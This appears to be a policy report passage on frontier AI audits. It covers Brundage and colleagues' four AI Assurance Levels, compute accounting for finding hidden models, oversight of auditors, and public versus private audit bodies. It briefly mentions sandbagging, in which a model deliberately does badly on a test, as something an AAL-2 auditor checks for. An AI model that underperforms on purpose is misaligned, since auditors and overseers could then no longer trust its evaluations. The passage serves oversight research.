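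An evaluator embedded at OpenAI on June 27 might have challenged the decision to let the ExploitGym test continue, if she had seen the alert and had someone to report it to. But someone who spends a year among the people she evaluates may come to share their assumptions, and she depends on the company for access. An embedded evaluator should at least be able to publish her disagreements without the company's permission.

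Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. In October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. It is unclear whether any of the six companies had appointed an auditor under the accord by December, or whether the embedded evaluators had started work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's name to show how much the auditor had to take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks examining one system to permanent inspection of a company that might be trying to cheat. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last column gives what Brundage and colleagues expected as of January 2026.

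| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Most of what the company tells her | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; deeper access to key systems, safety documents, records and staff | That the areas she sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
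| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; inspections of computing hardware and facilities | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

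Suppose Larkfield claims that its new model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor tests the model for three weeks and reports that she found no evidence against the claim. But she may have missed an ability that only a more skilled tester could draw out, or Larkfield may have a more dangerous model that it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level, though they acknowledge that such work wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other fields.

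At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of Larkfield's own tests to see whether she gets the same results. She checks that the deployed model is the one she examined, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. She also interviews staff about whether they make decisions the way the policy describes. This would probably expose sloppy work or selective reporting of good results, but it wouldn't expose a well-hidden second model.

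An AAL-3 auditor could find most such models, because she would follow every major training run and compare it with Larkfield's use of computing power. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams assume Larkfield has the resources and the motive to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and think it may one day be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China.

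The higher levels also reduce "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. She might examine a developer's safest product and miss a riskier internal model, or test a model before an engineer gives it a new tool. She might find each component safe but overlook that the combination isn't, or confirm that the public service is secure while anyone in the lab can copy the weights. The first and last errors can arise with SOC 2 reports when readers treat an opinion on one service as an opinion on the whole company.

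### Why the top two levels aren't feasible yet

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is accounting for computing power, which they describe as technically hard to do well. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 65 million, the other 7 million could be idle time, breakdowns or the training of a secret model. To tell which, the auditor needs trustworthy records of what each chip was doing.

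Secure access is also a problem. A developer won't let outsiders examine its most valuable model freely if they might leak it, and an auditor doesn't want the developer to see the tests and train the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only with small systems that weren't in production.

AAL-4 would also need chips that can prove what they have run, logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and laboratories that take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. Auditors would make unannounced visits and pay employees who reveal hidden computing power.

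Some obstacles are organizational. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and the auditor can examine any decision and continuously read internal messages about safety. The limits on METR's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 show how far practice was from this level. There is also no agreement on how large a change to a model should invalidate an earlier finding.

The dates of early and late 2027 depended on large investments starting soon, and Brundage and colleagues called both dates uncertain. The dates look optimistic for arrangements that require developers to give up so much control, even if the technology is ready on time.

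### Where a SOC 2 style examination would fall

An ordinary SOC 2 report on an AI service doesn't reach even AAL-1, because nobody has to test the model for dangerous abilities. This is true even though accountants offer reasonable assurance in SOC 2 reports and AAL-1 offers only limited assurance. A SOC 2 auditor can be highly confident about a narrow claim, such as whether managers approved changes to the software, and still know nothing about the claims that matter for a frontier model.

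A SOC 2 style examination of Larkfield's safety framework would come closer. The auditor already handles evidence much like an AAL-2 auditor, because she inspects records and repeats some procedures instead of accepting management's word. She also has similar limitations, since she assumes that the samples are representative and would have trouble detecting a skillful fraud.

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor reports that she "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirms that the developer followed its release procedure. Larkfield's auditor could confirm that Larkfield followed its release procedure, but not that she had reproduced its evaluations. The engagement could reach AAL-2 if she hired an evaluation firm to repeat the tests, widened the boundary to include internal models and kept checking for changes between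 reports.

A SOC 2 auditor works within management's description of the system, so testing more samples wouldn't bring her audit up to AAL-3. At that level, every activity of the company is in scope unless someone agrees otherwise, and the auditor is no longer someone the company hires for a few months, pays and can replace.

The Illinois audit could fall at several points on this scale. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, which could support AAL-2, but the Act doesn't explicitly require her to test a model. A developer that wants a cheap audit could probably comply with an examination of its framework that resembles a SOC 2 examination but has a wider boundary.

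Fear of the penalty alone probably won't make developers pay for deeper audits than the law requires. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty for a developer's first failure to have an audit. Skipping the audit would still be foolish, because the developer would face bad publicity and larger penalties later.

### Who would oversee the auditors

Other accounting firms peer-review the firms that perform SOC 2 audits, and the Delve case exposed weaknesses in this system. Brundage and colleagues instead want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. One promising form of inspection would have a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access.

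The body would be private so that it could pay more than a government agency and change its rules quickly, but a government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI companies, auditors or a single government could capture it. They propose that it have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that more than one government have a role in appointing the board.

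California's registry is a modest version of this idea. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but outsiders can't easily complain about tests they never saw. Regular inspections would find problems that no complaint would reveal, but they aren't a guarantee. The PCAOB's oversight didn't prevent the fraud at BF Borgers.

Auditors' dependence on fees from developers would remain a problem. In other fields, independence rules often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10 percent limit and seven to stay within 15 percent. An auditor who worked only for frontier developers might not find that many. Brundage and colleagues conceded that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients. They wanted progress by the end of 2026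 on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors.

### Private firms or public bodies

Private firms carry out all SOC 2 examinations. Some researchers think governments should do the most sensitive part of frontier AI audits themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software and the accounts of public companies.

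They rated each industry on conditions such as how uncertain its risks are, how badly it can harm outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the necessary information is. Then they looked at who developed the audit methods, who collected the evidence, who judged it and who checked the auditors. Public bodies tended to be more involved where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves and collect it with the plants' staff.

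Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and run black-box tests, in which the tester only sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Public bodies should take part directly in the safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. These tests could reveal trade secrets or information useful for building weapons, and a private tester might be lenient with a developer that could hire a different tester the next year.

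The case studies support this less strongly than they may appear to. Stein and colleagues describe how regimes work but don't measure how well they work. They assume that a regime is effective if the type of auditor fits the conditions of the industry, so the study can't show that public auditors would catch more dangers. Some of their measurements are also crude. For instance, they measure public concern about an industry's risks by the number of news search results.

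The main argument for private auditors is capacity. Brundage and colleagues don't want to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and moving fast enough. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work, and they would have to compete with the developers to hire them. Governments can also have conflicts of interest, if they want their own country's companies to win or are large customers themselves. Tests run by public bodies can go wrong too, as some of the UK AI Security Institute's did in the summer of 2026.

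Both proposals leave governance audits to private firms with public oversight, and Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 would need government involvement. The proposals differ mainly on deep model tests at AAL-2 and AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues would entrust to accredited private auditors.

Whether a public body or a private firm should run a test probably depends on the risk. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require classified information, so a public body should run it. A private firm could test whether a model deletes a customer's files by mistake. In both cases, a private auditor could check the developer's records of the test and the release.
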